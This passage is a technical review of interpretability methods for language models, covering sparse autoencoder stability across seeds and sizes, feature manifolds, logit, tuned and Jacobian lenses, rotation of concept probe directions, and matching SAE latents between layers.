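Many researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a model's canonical units, a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down further. Leask and colleagues tested completeness using eight SAEs of 768 to 98,304 latents, trained at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Latents whose cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, so they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Latents with a closer match tended to increase it, because the combined SAE then represented the same thing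 twice.

The second-smallest SAE had 1,536 latents, and 657 of them had no counterpart in the smallest SAE. One of these 657 fired on the phrase "make sure". So the model may well have a feature even if a small SAE has no latent for it.

To test whether latents can be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the SAE with 49,152 latents. It approximated each direction as a sum of about four "meta-latents" from a dictionary of 2,304. The meta-latents for the Albert Einstein latent included ones for scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, but many latents in the large SAE were evidently not basic units.

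Even two SAEs of the same size can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one MLP of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed. They compared the SAEs using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one matching between two sets. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder both matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

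Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE still appeared in none of the others. Some of these latents were interpretable, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

The amount of disagreement depends on the type of SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other runs, again with a cosine threshold of 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table gives some of their results for dictionaries of 16,384 latents. JumpReLU is a variant of ReLU that learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.

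| SAE type | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with firing penalty | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

The older ReLU design is the most reproducible, but it needs nearly three times as many active latents as TopK to explain the same share of the variance. In the main TopK setting, the share of unstable latents fell early and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens.

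### Features that form curves

Some of the disagreement may arise because certain features aren't single directions. A feature can instead trace out a curve or surface in activation space, like the circle for days of the week, and researchers call this a feature manifold. An SAE can only add up straight directions, so it has to approximate a circle with several latents that each cover an arc. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as the number of latents grew into the dozens. The extra latents only divided the same circle into smaller arcs.

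Tiling manifolds could use up most of a large dictionary. Michaud and colleagues suppose that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with probability proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a manifold covered by $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE reduces its loss more by continuing to tile common manifolds than by representing rare features. They simulated an SAE with 100 million latents in which only the most common feature was a manifold. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, the SAE represented just 3 million features, because about 97 million latents tiled that one manifold.

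Nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real model, so we don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. Michaud and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. Their SAEs stopped tiling early when points on the toy manifolds also varied in distance from the centre.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for tiling in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five types of SAE at layer 19 and examined how each represented concepts such as days, years, colours and temperatures. All five spread each manifold over many more latents than its dimension requires. When representing years, most of the SAEs had some latents that fired on a particular final digit, and therefore every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues argue that tiling also explains part of the seed problem, since two runs can divide the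 same curve at different places and both represent it well.

### What Matryoshka SAEs repair

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. It nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and requires each to reconstruct the activations on its own. Suppose the first 1,000 latents include one for "starts with S" but none for "short". The S latent then has to fire on "short" when only those 1,000 are available, because no other latent can supply the S direction. In a toy model with parent and child features, an ordinary SAE's parent latent switched off whenever one of its children was active, while the Matryoshka SAE avoided this.

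*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the nested design of Matryoshka SAEs substantially reduces absorption, splitting and the merging of unrelated features on Gemma-2-2B. The design doesn't guarantee that two training runs, or two sparsity levels, will produce the same latents. Matryoshka SAEs, one of the five types that Bhalla and colleagues tested, don't keep manifolds whole either.

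The evidence for reduced absorption also comes from a narrow test. *Tree SAE* (2026), which presents a later method for learning a hierarchy of latents, still measures absorption and splitting with first-letter tasks. Good results on these tasks are encouraging, but they don't show that a latent for deception would fire on every kind of deception.

Gerasimov and colleagues addressed the seed problem by pooling latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates and building a new SAE from the most reproducible ones. After brief further training, this SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. The method requires training several SAEs to get one, and the further training made some of the latents less reproducible.

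### A death and two births

Feature splitting can distort a comparison of layers. Suppose a model represents animals identically at layers 10 and 11. The SAE for layer 10 has an "animal" latent, which fires on 1,000 tokens of a test text. The SAE for layer 11 happens to split this latent into "dog", which fires on 400 of those tokens, and "other animal", which fires on the remaining 600.

A researcher matches the latents one to one by their firing patterns. She measures overlap as the number of tokens on which both latents fire, divided by the number on which at least one fires, and counts two latents as a match only if their overlap is at least 0.7. "Animal" has an overlap of 0.4 with "dog" and 0.6 with "other animal", so it has no match. She reports that one feature disappeared between the layers and two new ones appeared, although the model changed nothing between those layers.

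If she matches by direction instead, she may get a different answer. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, the parent latent kept its direction after absorption, and the child's direction became the sum of the original parent and child directions. By analogy, "other animal" would have a cosine similarity of 1 with the old "animal" latent. She would report that "animal" survived unchanged and that "dog" was new, and she would miss that the surviving latent no longer fires on the 400 tokens.

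A real change between layers could produce the same data. For example, layer 11 might compute whether an animal is a dog, while layer 10 doesn't. We can't tell from the two dictionaries alone whether this is the case.

### Controls for a stability claim

Training SAEs of several sizes can help show whether a difference between layers comes from the model or from the dictionaries. If a larger SAE trained on layer 10 also contains "dog" and "other animal", as the layer 11 SAE does, the difference came from the dictionaries. If "dog" appears at layer 11 in every size of dictionary and at layer 10 in none, the model's representation has probably changed between the layers. A comparison at a single size can't distinguish these cases, because dictionaries with the same number of latents may split a concept at one layer and not at the other.

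She also needs to know how well two SAEs agree when only the seed differs. Paulo and Belrose's two SAEs for a single layer shared only 42% of their latents. Suppose that 35% of the latents at one layer of Pythia-160M had a match at the next. Of the 65% without a match, 58 percentage points could come from differences between the SAEs rather than changes in the features.

The baseline must be measured at the layers being compared, because it varies with depth. Gerasimov and colleagues found fewer unstable latents at later layers in GPT-2 and Gemma-2, though some Pythia models did not follow this trend. In GPT-2, most latents with a match at the next layer also reappeared across seeds. Matching could therefore rise with depth simply because later layers are easier for SAEs to describe consistently.

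Sharing a seed can also inflate agreement between SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this partly explains Balagansky and colleagues' earlier success in matching latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2. Using a different seed for every SAE, in both the baseline and the comparison, removes this problem.

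The matching rule should let several latents correspond to one. In the animal example, the researcher could measure what share of each new latent's firing falls on tokens where the old "animal" latent also fires. The share is 100% for both "dog" and "other animal", and together they cover all 1,000 "animal" tokens, so she would correctly report a split. Because "animal" doesn't closely resemble either new latent, she has to compare it with the two combined rather than just look up each latent's nearest neighbour.

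Allowing many-to-one matches barely changes the seed results, however. For SAEs of equal size on the same layer, Gerasimov and colleagues let several latents share a partner and got almost the same set of matched latents as with the one-to-one Hungarian algorithm. Paulo and Belrose also found little difference between the two methods. Many-to-one matching matters mainly when one dictionary splits features more finely than the other.

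Crosscoders avoid the matching step, which is why He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, used one to compare checkpoints. But their training also rewards sparse firing, so the argument for absorption applies to crosscoders too. A crosscoder's "animal" latent could stay inactive on dogs at every layer.

### Unstable latents in a stable model

The seed experiments give a strong reason not to treat unstable latents as evidence of an unstable model. In each experiment, both SAEs read activations from the same fixed weights, so the model did not change between them. More than half of the latents on Pythia-160M still failed to match.

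Two dictionaries can describe the same structure perfectly without sharing a latent. For example, an SAE might cover a feature that lies on a circle in a plane with three latents pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, while a second run places its latents at 60°, 180° and 300°. Positive combinations of either set can reach every point on the circle. But each latent is 60° from its nearest neighbour in the other run, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no latents match at a threshold of 0.7. Comparing the planes that the latents span would show complete agreement, because both sets span the same plane.

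Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. Individual unstable latents almost never reappeared in other runs, but the subspace they spanned in one run approximated the corresponding subspace in other runs well. They reproduced the effect with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had their own directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

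In GPT-2, the unstable latents had an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions they spread over) of about 60% of the model's 768 dimensions, or some 450 to 500. Two random subspaces that large would overlap a good deal by chance, so the GPT-2 result is less striking than it sounds. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that the synthetic data show one way instability can arise, but don't prove that every unstable latent arises that way.

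Their evidence on function is stronger. Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate. Removing the unstable ones still damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much less. Many unstable latents responded to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. Unstable latents fire on about 0.18% of tokens on average. These results are reassuring about the average unstable latent but less so for a monitor, because a latent that matters only in rare, dangerous conversations would hardly affect an average over ordinary text.

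When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, so not every kind of dictionary would pass the same tests. Automatic descriptions of the remaining latents could still score well, so a plausible description is poor evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned.

Groups of latents also have somewhat similar arrangements in different models. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired latents from two models by how closely their firing matched on the same text. They then compared how the paired latents were arranged in each model's space, using measures that ignore rotation. For pairs of models such as Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the arrangements at middle layers were much more alike than with random pairing.

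Random pairing is an easy baseline to beat, and Lan and colleagues compared it with a favourable set of pairs. They kept only pairs that shared a keyword among their most strongly activating tokens, and their main results leave out cases where several latents had the same partner, which is what splitting would produce. Scores stayed high when they put those cases back. The result therefore supports a common geometry among the latents that match, but provides little evidence about the ones that don't.

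Latents from different models can fire in similar patterns even when their effects on the output seem to differ. Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs for two one-layer models that differed only in their random seeds. The median latent's firing had a correlation of 0.72 with that of its best match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for individual neurons. One pair of latents fired on abbreviations of the journal name PLOS ONE with a correlation of 0.98, yet their effects on the scores of possible next tokens were negatively correlated. Both strongly promoted the full stop that comes next in such citations. Their effects differed on tokens that were already very unlikely, where a difference barely changes the model's predictions.

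## How the coordinates of the residual stream change from layer to layer

Researchers can compare layers without training a dictionary for each one by using the model's own output matrix, which turns the last activation into a score for each possible next token. They can apply the same matrix to an activation from the middle of the network. If the resulting scores make sense, the middle and last layers probably share at least part of their coordinate system.

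### The logit lens

The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies the output matrix at every layer. For an activation $h_\ell$ it computes

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell),$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation step. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the model would predict if it stopped at layer $\ell$.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, spell out what this leaves out. The last activation is $h_\ell$ plus the update $F_k$ from every later layer,

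$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1}),$$

and the logit lens sets the whole sum to zero. That does little harm near the end of the network, where few updates remain. In GPT-2 the lens also works reasonably well further back. But in GPT-Neo-2.7B it gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21, and in BLOOM and OPT-125M its top guess at more than half the layers is often the token the model has just read.

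Several things could cause these failures. The model may not have computed a prediction yet, since the first activations encode little more than the current token. Later layers may add roughly the same vector to every activation, so applying the output matrix before that vector is added gives distorted scores. Or early and late layers may represent the same property along different directions. Only this last possibility is a change of coordinates, and we can't tell from a failed logit lens which explanation is correct.

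The lens favours some tokens over others whatever the text, which is some evidence for a missing constant. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B over many texts. At most layers, this average differed from the model's average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

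### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ represents the average of the missing updates, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts layer $\ell$'s coordinates into those of the last layer. Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, not the model's weights, to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final predictions. In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the trained lens predicts the next token much better than the logit lens, with far less bias.

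Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of the activations at different layers of Pythia 12B, which describe how much the activations vary along each direction. Two outlier coordinates that appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. Without them, the similarity between two layers fell smoothly as the distance between the layers grew.

This drift doesn't by itself show that any feature has moved. Suppose one layer represents a single feature, along the first coordinate, and the next layer adds an unrelated feature along the second. If both have variance 1, the covariance matrices are

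$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and their cosine similarity, treating each matrix as a list of numbers, is $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$. The covariance has drifted, but the first feature is exactly where it was. The opposite can happen too. If the two features now swap coordinates, the second matrix stays the same although both directions have turned by 90°.

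A better test is to take the map trained at one layer and apply it unchanged at another. Belrose and colleagues did this for every pair of layers in Pythia 12B and found that the prediction loss rose only modestly between nearby layers. The loss tended to rise more when the two layers' covariances were less similar (the rank correlation between the increase and the similarity was −0.78), so in practice covariance drift does indicate where a readout will stop working. Maps transferred worse from layers with the outlier coordinates to layers without them than in the other direction.

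The change is also uneven across the network. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained similar maps on eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote each map's matrix as $I + A_\ell$, took the directions that $A_\ell$ transforms most strongly, and compared the subspaces spanned by these directions at neighbouring layers. Similarity rose over roughly the first 20% of the network, stayed nearly level for the next 59% and fell over the last 21%. Because $A_\ell$ is only the correction, these subspaces show where the readout needs adjusting and would not include information that the output matrix can already decode.

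### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute their map from the model's own later layers instead of training one. For their Jacobian lens, they run a prompt through the model, pick a layer $\ell$ and a token $t$, and use derivatives to compute how a very small change to that activation would change the last layer's activation at the same token and at every later token $t'$. For each pair of tokens, these derivatives form a Jacobian, a square matrix that gives the effect of every input coordinate on every output coordinate.

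A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the general effect of an activation with the particular use that this prompt makes of it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over token positions and then over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, which leaves one matrix per layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

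If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is just the logit lens. (In practice they stop one layer before the end, because including the last layer can make the readings noisier.)

A two-coordinate model shows what the matrix corrects. Suppose an early layer represents "red" along the first coordinate, but the output matrix reads "red" from the second. In between, a layer subtracts the first coordinate's value from the first coordinate and adds it to the second. An early activation of $(1, 0)$ therefore ends up as $(0, 1)$. The logit lens looks at the second coordinate of the early activation and finds nothing. The Jacobian lens computes

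$$J\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

and finds "red".

In this example the Jacobian is the same for every input, but in a real model it varies. If the middle layer added the value to the second coordinate on half of all prompts and subtracted it on the other half, the two effects would average to zero and the lens would miss "red". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a variant that sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately within each. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) attributes further error to the curvature of the later layers' computation, which no linear map can reproduce. Both the averaging and the curvature cause larger errors at earlier layers.

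### Where the Jacobian lens works

In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. Before that, its top tokens are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they are just the model's next-token prediction.

One prompt required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. From 38% depth onwards, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also produced "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments before 58% depth. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the comparison on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens recovered more of the steps than the logit lens on every set, though only modestly more on two. Averaging over as few as ten prompts was enough for the Jacobian lens to outperform both the logit lens and the third lens tested.

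*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found a similar pattern in Minerva-7B, using prompts on which the model suppressed a word. Between 61% and 94% depth, the Jacobian lens detected the suppressed word on 25 prompts, including all 21 on which the logit lens detected it. In the first 35% of the network the totals were 14 and 12, but six prompts favoured one lens and four the other, which looks like noise. All these counts are small. Results for the Jacobian lens on other models are mixed. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that it did not replicate on GPT-2, while commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues include Neel Nanda's independent replication of some of the findings on an open model.

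The lens also measures fairly directly how far the coordinates have changed. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the direction at layer $\ell$ that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce a particular token. The matching row of $W_U$ is the direction for the same token at the output. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the two are nearly perpendicular. Their average cosine similarity rises from near zero to about 0.7 between 38% and 58% depth, and approaches 1 in the last few layers. The change between adjacent layers can be slight. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* warns that recording activations one layer too early gives a matrix with a cosine of 0.96 to the correct one, a difference that is easy to mistake for noise.

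Gurnee and colleagues leave open why the lens finds nothing readable in the first third of the layers. Those layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or they may contain it in a form that the lens's averaged derivative misses. One of their experiments suggests that something in the model does change at about 38% depth. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the country's name with a weighted mixture of two countries' embeddings. In the early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as they changed the weights. From about 38% depth onward, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This measurement doesn't use the lens, so a flaw in the lens can't explain the result.

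The lens itself probably also explains some of the failure to read early layers. *U-Space* (2026) mentions a modified version, the R-Lens, that limits the build-up of error in the derivatives and gives cleaner readings at earlier layers. This suggests that those layers contain some content the original lens fails to detect.

### How far concept directions rotate

Both lenses are limited to single tokens, as Barez and colleagues point out for the Jacobian lens. A concept like credibility may not correspond to any single token, but researchers can compute a probe direction for it at each layer and compare the directions.

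Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, studied 17 concepts, including deception, sentiment and negation, in 29 base models, for a total of 493 combinations of concept and model. Each concept had about 250 pairs of sentences, with one sentence that expressed the concept and one that was meant not to. At every layer, Henry computed the concept's direction as the difference between the mean last-token activations of the two groups of sentences.

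The separation between the two kinds of sentence varies with depth, often with more than one peak. Henry divided the network at the low points between peaks. A companion paper, *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), calls each resulting stretch of layers a concept allocation zone. A concept has an average of 2.2 zones per model. The concept's directions at the first and last layers of a zone had an average cosine similarity of 0.285, which corresponds to an angle of about 73°. The cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5% of these pairs and below 0.1 in 15.4%.

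Noise could lower these cosines even if nothing rotated. To check, Henry split the sentence pairs in half and computed the direction from each half at the same layer. In seven models the two directions agreed with an average cosine of 0.970. But Henry measured this at the layer where the concept separates best, and the directions at the start of a zone are noisier. Suppose that the halves agreed at only 0.5 there. If the errors at the two layers are independent, correcting for them gives a true cosine of about

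$$\frac{0.285}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.970}} \approx 0.41,$$

or 66°. So the rotation would still be large under a pessimistic guess about the noise.

The exact average depends partly on how the network is divided into zones, because longer zones show more rotation. The largest rotation between neighbouring layers is a more reliable measure, because it hardly depends on zone length. The average cosine for that rotation is 0.62. Henry also ignores the sign of every cosine, so a direction that reversed completely would count as not having rotated.

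The evidence is weaker for Henry's view that a direction settles once its zone ends. The average cosine across just the next layer was 0.828, which is still a turn of 34°, and Henry didn't measure whether the direction lasts until the output. Removing the direction just after the zone weakened the concept more than removing it at the peak in 69% of pairs. But when Henry compared these layers with others at similar depth, the figure fell to 53%, no better than chance. Later layers seem to be better places to intervene whether or not the direction has settled, perhaps because the model has fewer layers left to rebuild the concept.

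### Probes that transfer between layers

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction that looks much more stable. They gave Gemma-3-27B, an open 62-layer model from Google, thousands of choices between two tasks and used its choices to estimate how strongly it preferred each task. They then trained linear probes at 20 layers to predict these preferences from the activation at the end of the task prompt.

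The probe at layer 2 already predicted the preferences fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6. The correlation rose smoothly and levelled off around layers 26 to 35, where it reached 0.825. From layer 26 onwards, the probes pointed in similar directions. Neighbouring probes had cosine similarities of at least 0.8, and even distant probes in the late block (layers 29 to 59) had similarities of at least 0.5. A probe trained at any of the layers from 26 on worked almost as well at the others. Probes from early layers were close to perpendicular to the late ones, and each group worked poorly at the other's layers.

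This is consistent with Henry's result, although the two seem to conflict at first. Henry's zones cover the whole network, starting at the first layer, so many comparisons must be between an early direction and a middle or late one. That comparison would also give a low cosine in Gemma, where the preference probes rotate a great deal, mostly before layer 26.

A probe keeps some accuracy even when the direction it reads has rotated by a large angle. In the earlier example of a rotated harm direction, the AUC would fall from 0.983 to 0.86 at a cosine of 0.5, and to 0.73 at 0.285. Real probes can do better, because two probes give nearly the same predictions if their weights differ only along directions in which the activations hardly vary. This may be why Gilg and colleagues' late probes transfer so well at cosines as low as 0.5.

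The studies disagree about timing. Most of Henry's concepts settle in the last 15–30% of the network, whereas the preference direction is stable from about 42% of the way through. Part of Henry's figure comes from the method, since the last zone always ends at the final layer. Gilg and colleagues tracked only one property in one model, which may not be typical. If Llama-3.1-8B resembles Gemma, the engineer's harm probe from layer 17 has a good chance of working at layer 25, because both layers are past the 42% point, at 53% and 78%. If harm behaves more like Henry's concepts, the probe could lose much of its accuracy.

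### Does the learned map translate or compute?

Rotating the whole residual stream changes its directions without changing what they represent, so rotation between layers isn't evidence that a concept has changed. Researchers can fit a map between two layers and check whether a readout from one layer works on the mapped activations of the other. If it does, the map may have translated the representation into new coordinates, or it may have computed something that the model had not computed yet.

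A lens that uses a learned linear map may add information that the model has not yet computed. Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Hernandez and colleagues in which a linear map turned the representation of Miles Davis into that of "trumpet". If such a lens returns "trumpet" at an early layer, the model may so far have represented only the musician, and the lens may have supplied the instrument.

The tuned lens does seem to jump ahead like this. On the Mars prompt, it returned "red" from 38% depth onwards, at layers where the Jacobian lens still showed "color" or "Mars". It recovered fewer intermediate steps than either other lens on the six sets of prompts, and almost none on two of them. Yet at every depth it was the best of the three at predicting the model's next token, and the Jacobian lens was the worst. The training objective explains this, because a map that outputs "red" matches the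 final output better than one that outputs "Mars".

A learned map's success at the very first layers deserves particular suspicion. In two 32-billion-parameter models, Lombardo and colleagues' maps ranked the model's final prediction first about 20% of the time from layer 1, out of a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, while the logit lens almost never did. They conclude that the predictive information is present from the start but misaligned with the output. But the current token alone is often enough to guess the next one ("States" often follows "United"), and a learned map can pick up such pairs from its training text. In Sonnet 4.5, the early tuned lens did even less, since its matrix was practically the identity and its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant $b_\ell$, which doesn't depend on the input.

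The Jacobian lens is less prone to this problem because, as *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes, it is derived from the model's computation rather than fitted to a decoding objective. But $J_\ell$ also includes the average effect of all later layers, so it isn't a pure change of coordinates. If representing Mars usually led the model to say "red", the lens would show "red" as soon as the model represented Mars. Averaging over many contexts makes this less likely, because most texts that mention Mars don't go on to discuss its colour.

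Interventions are a better test of whether a lens has found something the model uses. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments on multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate step changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. The tuned lens also captures some of what the model uses. Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most influenced its predictions, and removing them from the activations tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's own output.

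### Directions that steer but do not decode

A lens can also fail at a layer where the model responds strongly to a direction. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task such as giving a word's antonym. Nadaf computed each one by averaging the activations on 15 prompts that contained worked examples of the task and subtracting the average for 15 prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the residual stream should make the model do the task with no examples in the prompt.

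Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models. For each of the 72 combinations, Nadaf checked whether steering produced correct answers more than 10% of the time, and whether the logit lens at its best layer ranked the right answer among its top ten tokens more than 10% of the time. Nadaf had expected to find cases where the lens could decode the answer but steering failed, but there were only three. In ten combinations, steering worked although the lens could not decode the answer at any layer.

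The function vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only at layers 28 to 32. Even vectors that steered the model with over 90% accuracy gave an incoherent list of tokens when Nadaf applied the output matrix to them directly. This makes sense if a function vector represents the instruction "give the antonym" rather than a particular antonym. Later layers would then carry out the instruction, so the answer wouldn't need to be present at the layer where the vector is added.

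Different coordinates at early layers might still explain the failed readings. Nadaf tested this with a simplified tuned lens, which closed only 1 of 14 gaps between steering and decoding. But this lens could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, so it could not undo a rotation, and the test is weak evidence about whether the answer was there in rotated form. A small nonlinear probe found the answer in five of the ten cases where the logit lens had failed, so the activations did contain the information in those cases. In the other five, no decoder that Nadaf tried could find it.

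Gilg and colleagues found the reverse in the later layers of Gemma. At layer 23, they added the preference direction to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. Varying the strength moved the rate at which the model chose the first task from about 1% to 99%. The effect was concentrated in layers 17 to 26 and collapsed above layer 35, even though the direction was still stable there and probes could still predict preferences from it. Perhaps the tokens that determine the choice had already received the relevant information from the task descriptions. In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe predicted preferences more accurately than in Gemma, with a correlation of 0.946, but in a small pilot, steering along its direction had almost no effect at any of the six layers tested.

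## Which features persist from one layer to the next

A probe follows one labelled concept. To follow many features at once, researchers train an SAE at each layer and match latents across layers. Latents are numbered arbitrarily, so latent 12 at layer 19 need not correspond to latent 12 at layer 20. Researchers therefore have to match them by comparing their weights or the texts on which they fire.

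### Pairing latents by their weights

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, proposed a method called SAE Match that needs no text at all. It takes two SAEs with the same number of latents and looks for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that brings the decoder directions as close together as possible overall:

$$\min_\pi \sum_i \lVert d_i - d'_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2.$$

This is a linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves. The main version of the method compares both encoder and decoder weights, but decoder weights alone did just as well, while encoder weights alone did badly.

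The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, where latent $i$ fires only if its input exceeds a learned threshold $\theta_i$. Activation vectors get longer with depth, and the thresholds grow with them, but the decoder columns stay about the same length. Balagansky and colleagues therefore "fold" the thresholds into the weights. They multiply each decoder column by $\theta_i$ and divide the matching encoder weights and offset by $\theta_i$, which makes every threshold 1 and leaves the SAE's output unchanged. The length of a decoder column then reflects the size of its latent's contribution.

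Expanding the square shows what folding does to the decoder part of the matching. The squared lengths add up to the same total under every pairing, so for columns that start at length one, the best pairing is the one that maximises

$$\sum_i \theta_i\,\theta'_{\pi(i)}\cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}).$$

Folding gives more weight to pairs with high thresholds, whereas without it every pair counts equally. If all the latents at a layer had the same threshold, the thresholds would factor out and the pairing would stay the same. Folding can therefore change the decoder pairing only if thresholds differ between latents within a layer, and growth between layers can't change it by itself.

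The evidence that folding helps is mixed. Balagansky and colleagues found that folding produced pairs that had more similar descriptions and fired together more often. But in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found that it had almost no effect on finding pairs between layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B, though it did help to rescale the activations afterwards. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity predicted the next layer's activations better than any one-to-one pairing.

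A one-to-one pairing matches every latent with another, even if no good match exists, and it can't represent a latent that splits in two. Any method based on directions will also miss a feature that fires on the same tokens at both layers but whose direction has rotated between them.

### Pairing latents by their firing

The alternative is to run text through the model and see which latents fire together. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 Small in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, using 10 million tokens of text and 24,576 latents at each of 12 layers. For every pair of latents in adjacent layers, they computed the correlation between firing strengths and three measures of overlap. The first is the overlap from the earlier animal example. The second, sufficiency, is how often the latent in the later layer fires when the one in the earlier layer does.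 The third, necessity, is how often the latent in the earlier layer fires when the one in the later layer does.

The directed measures can detect splits. "Animal" and "dog" have an overlap of only 0.4 but a necessity of 1, because "animal" fires whenever "dog" does.

Comparing when latents fire also has limitations. Most latents fire rarely, and even over 10 million tokens, 86% of the pairs between layers 4 and 5 fired together ten times or fewer. Two latents can fire together for unrelated reasons. Because the method compares latents at the same token, a feature that attention copies to a later token appears to vanish.

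### How many latents survive a layer

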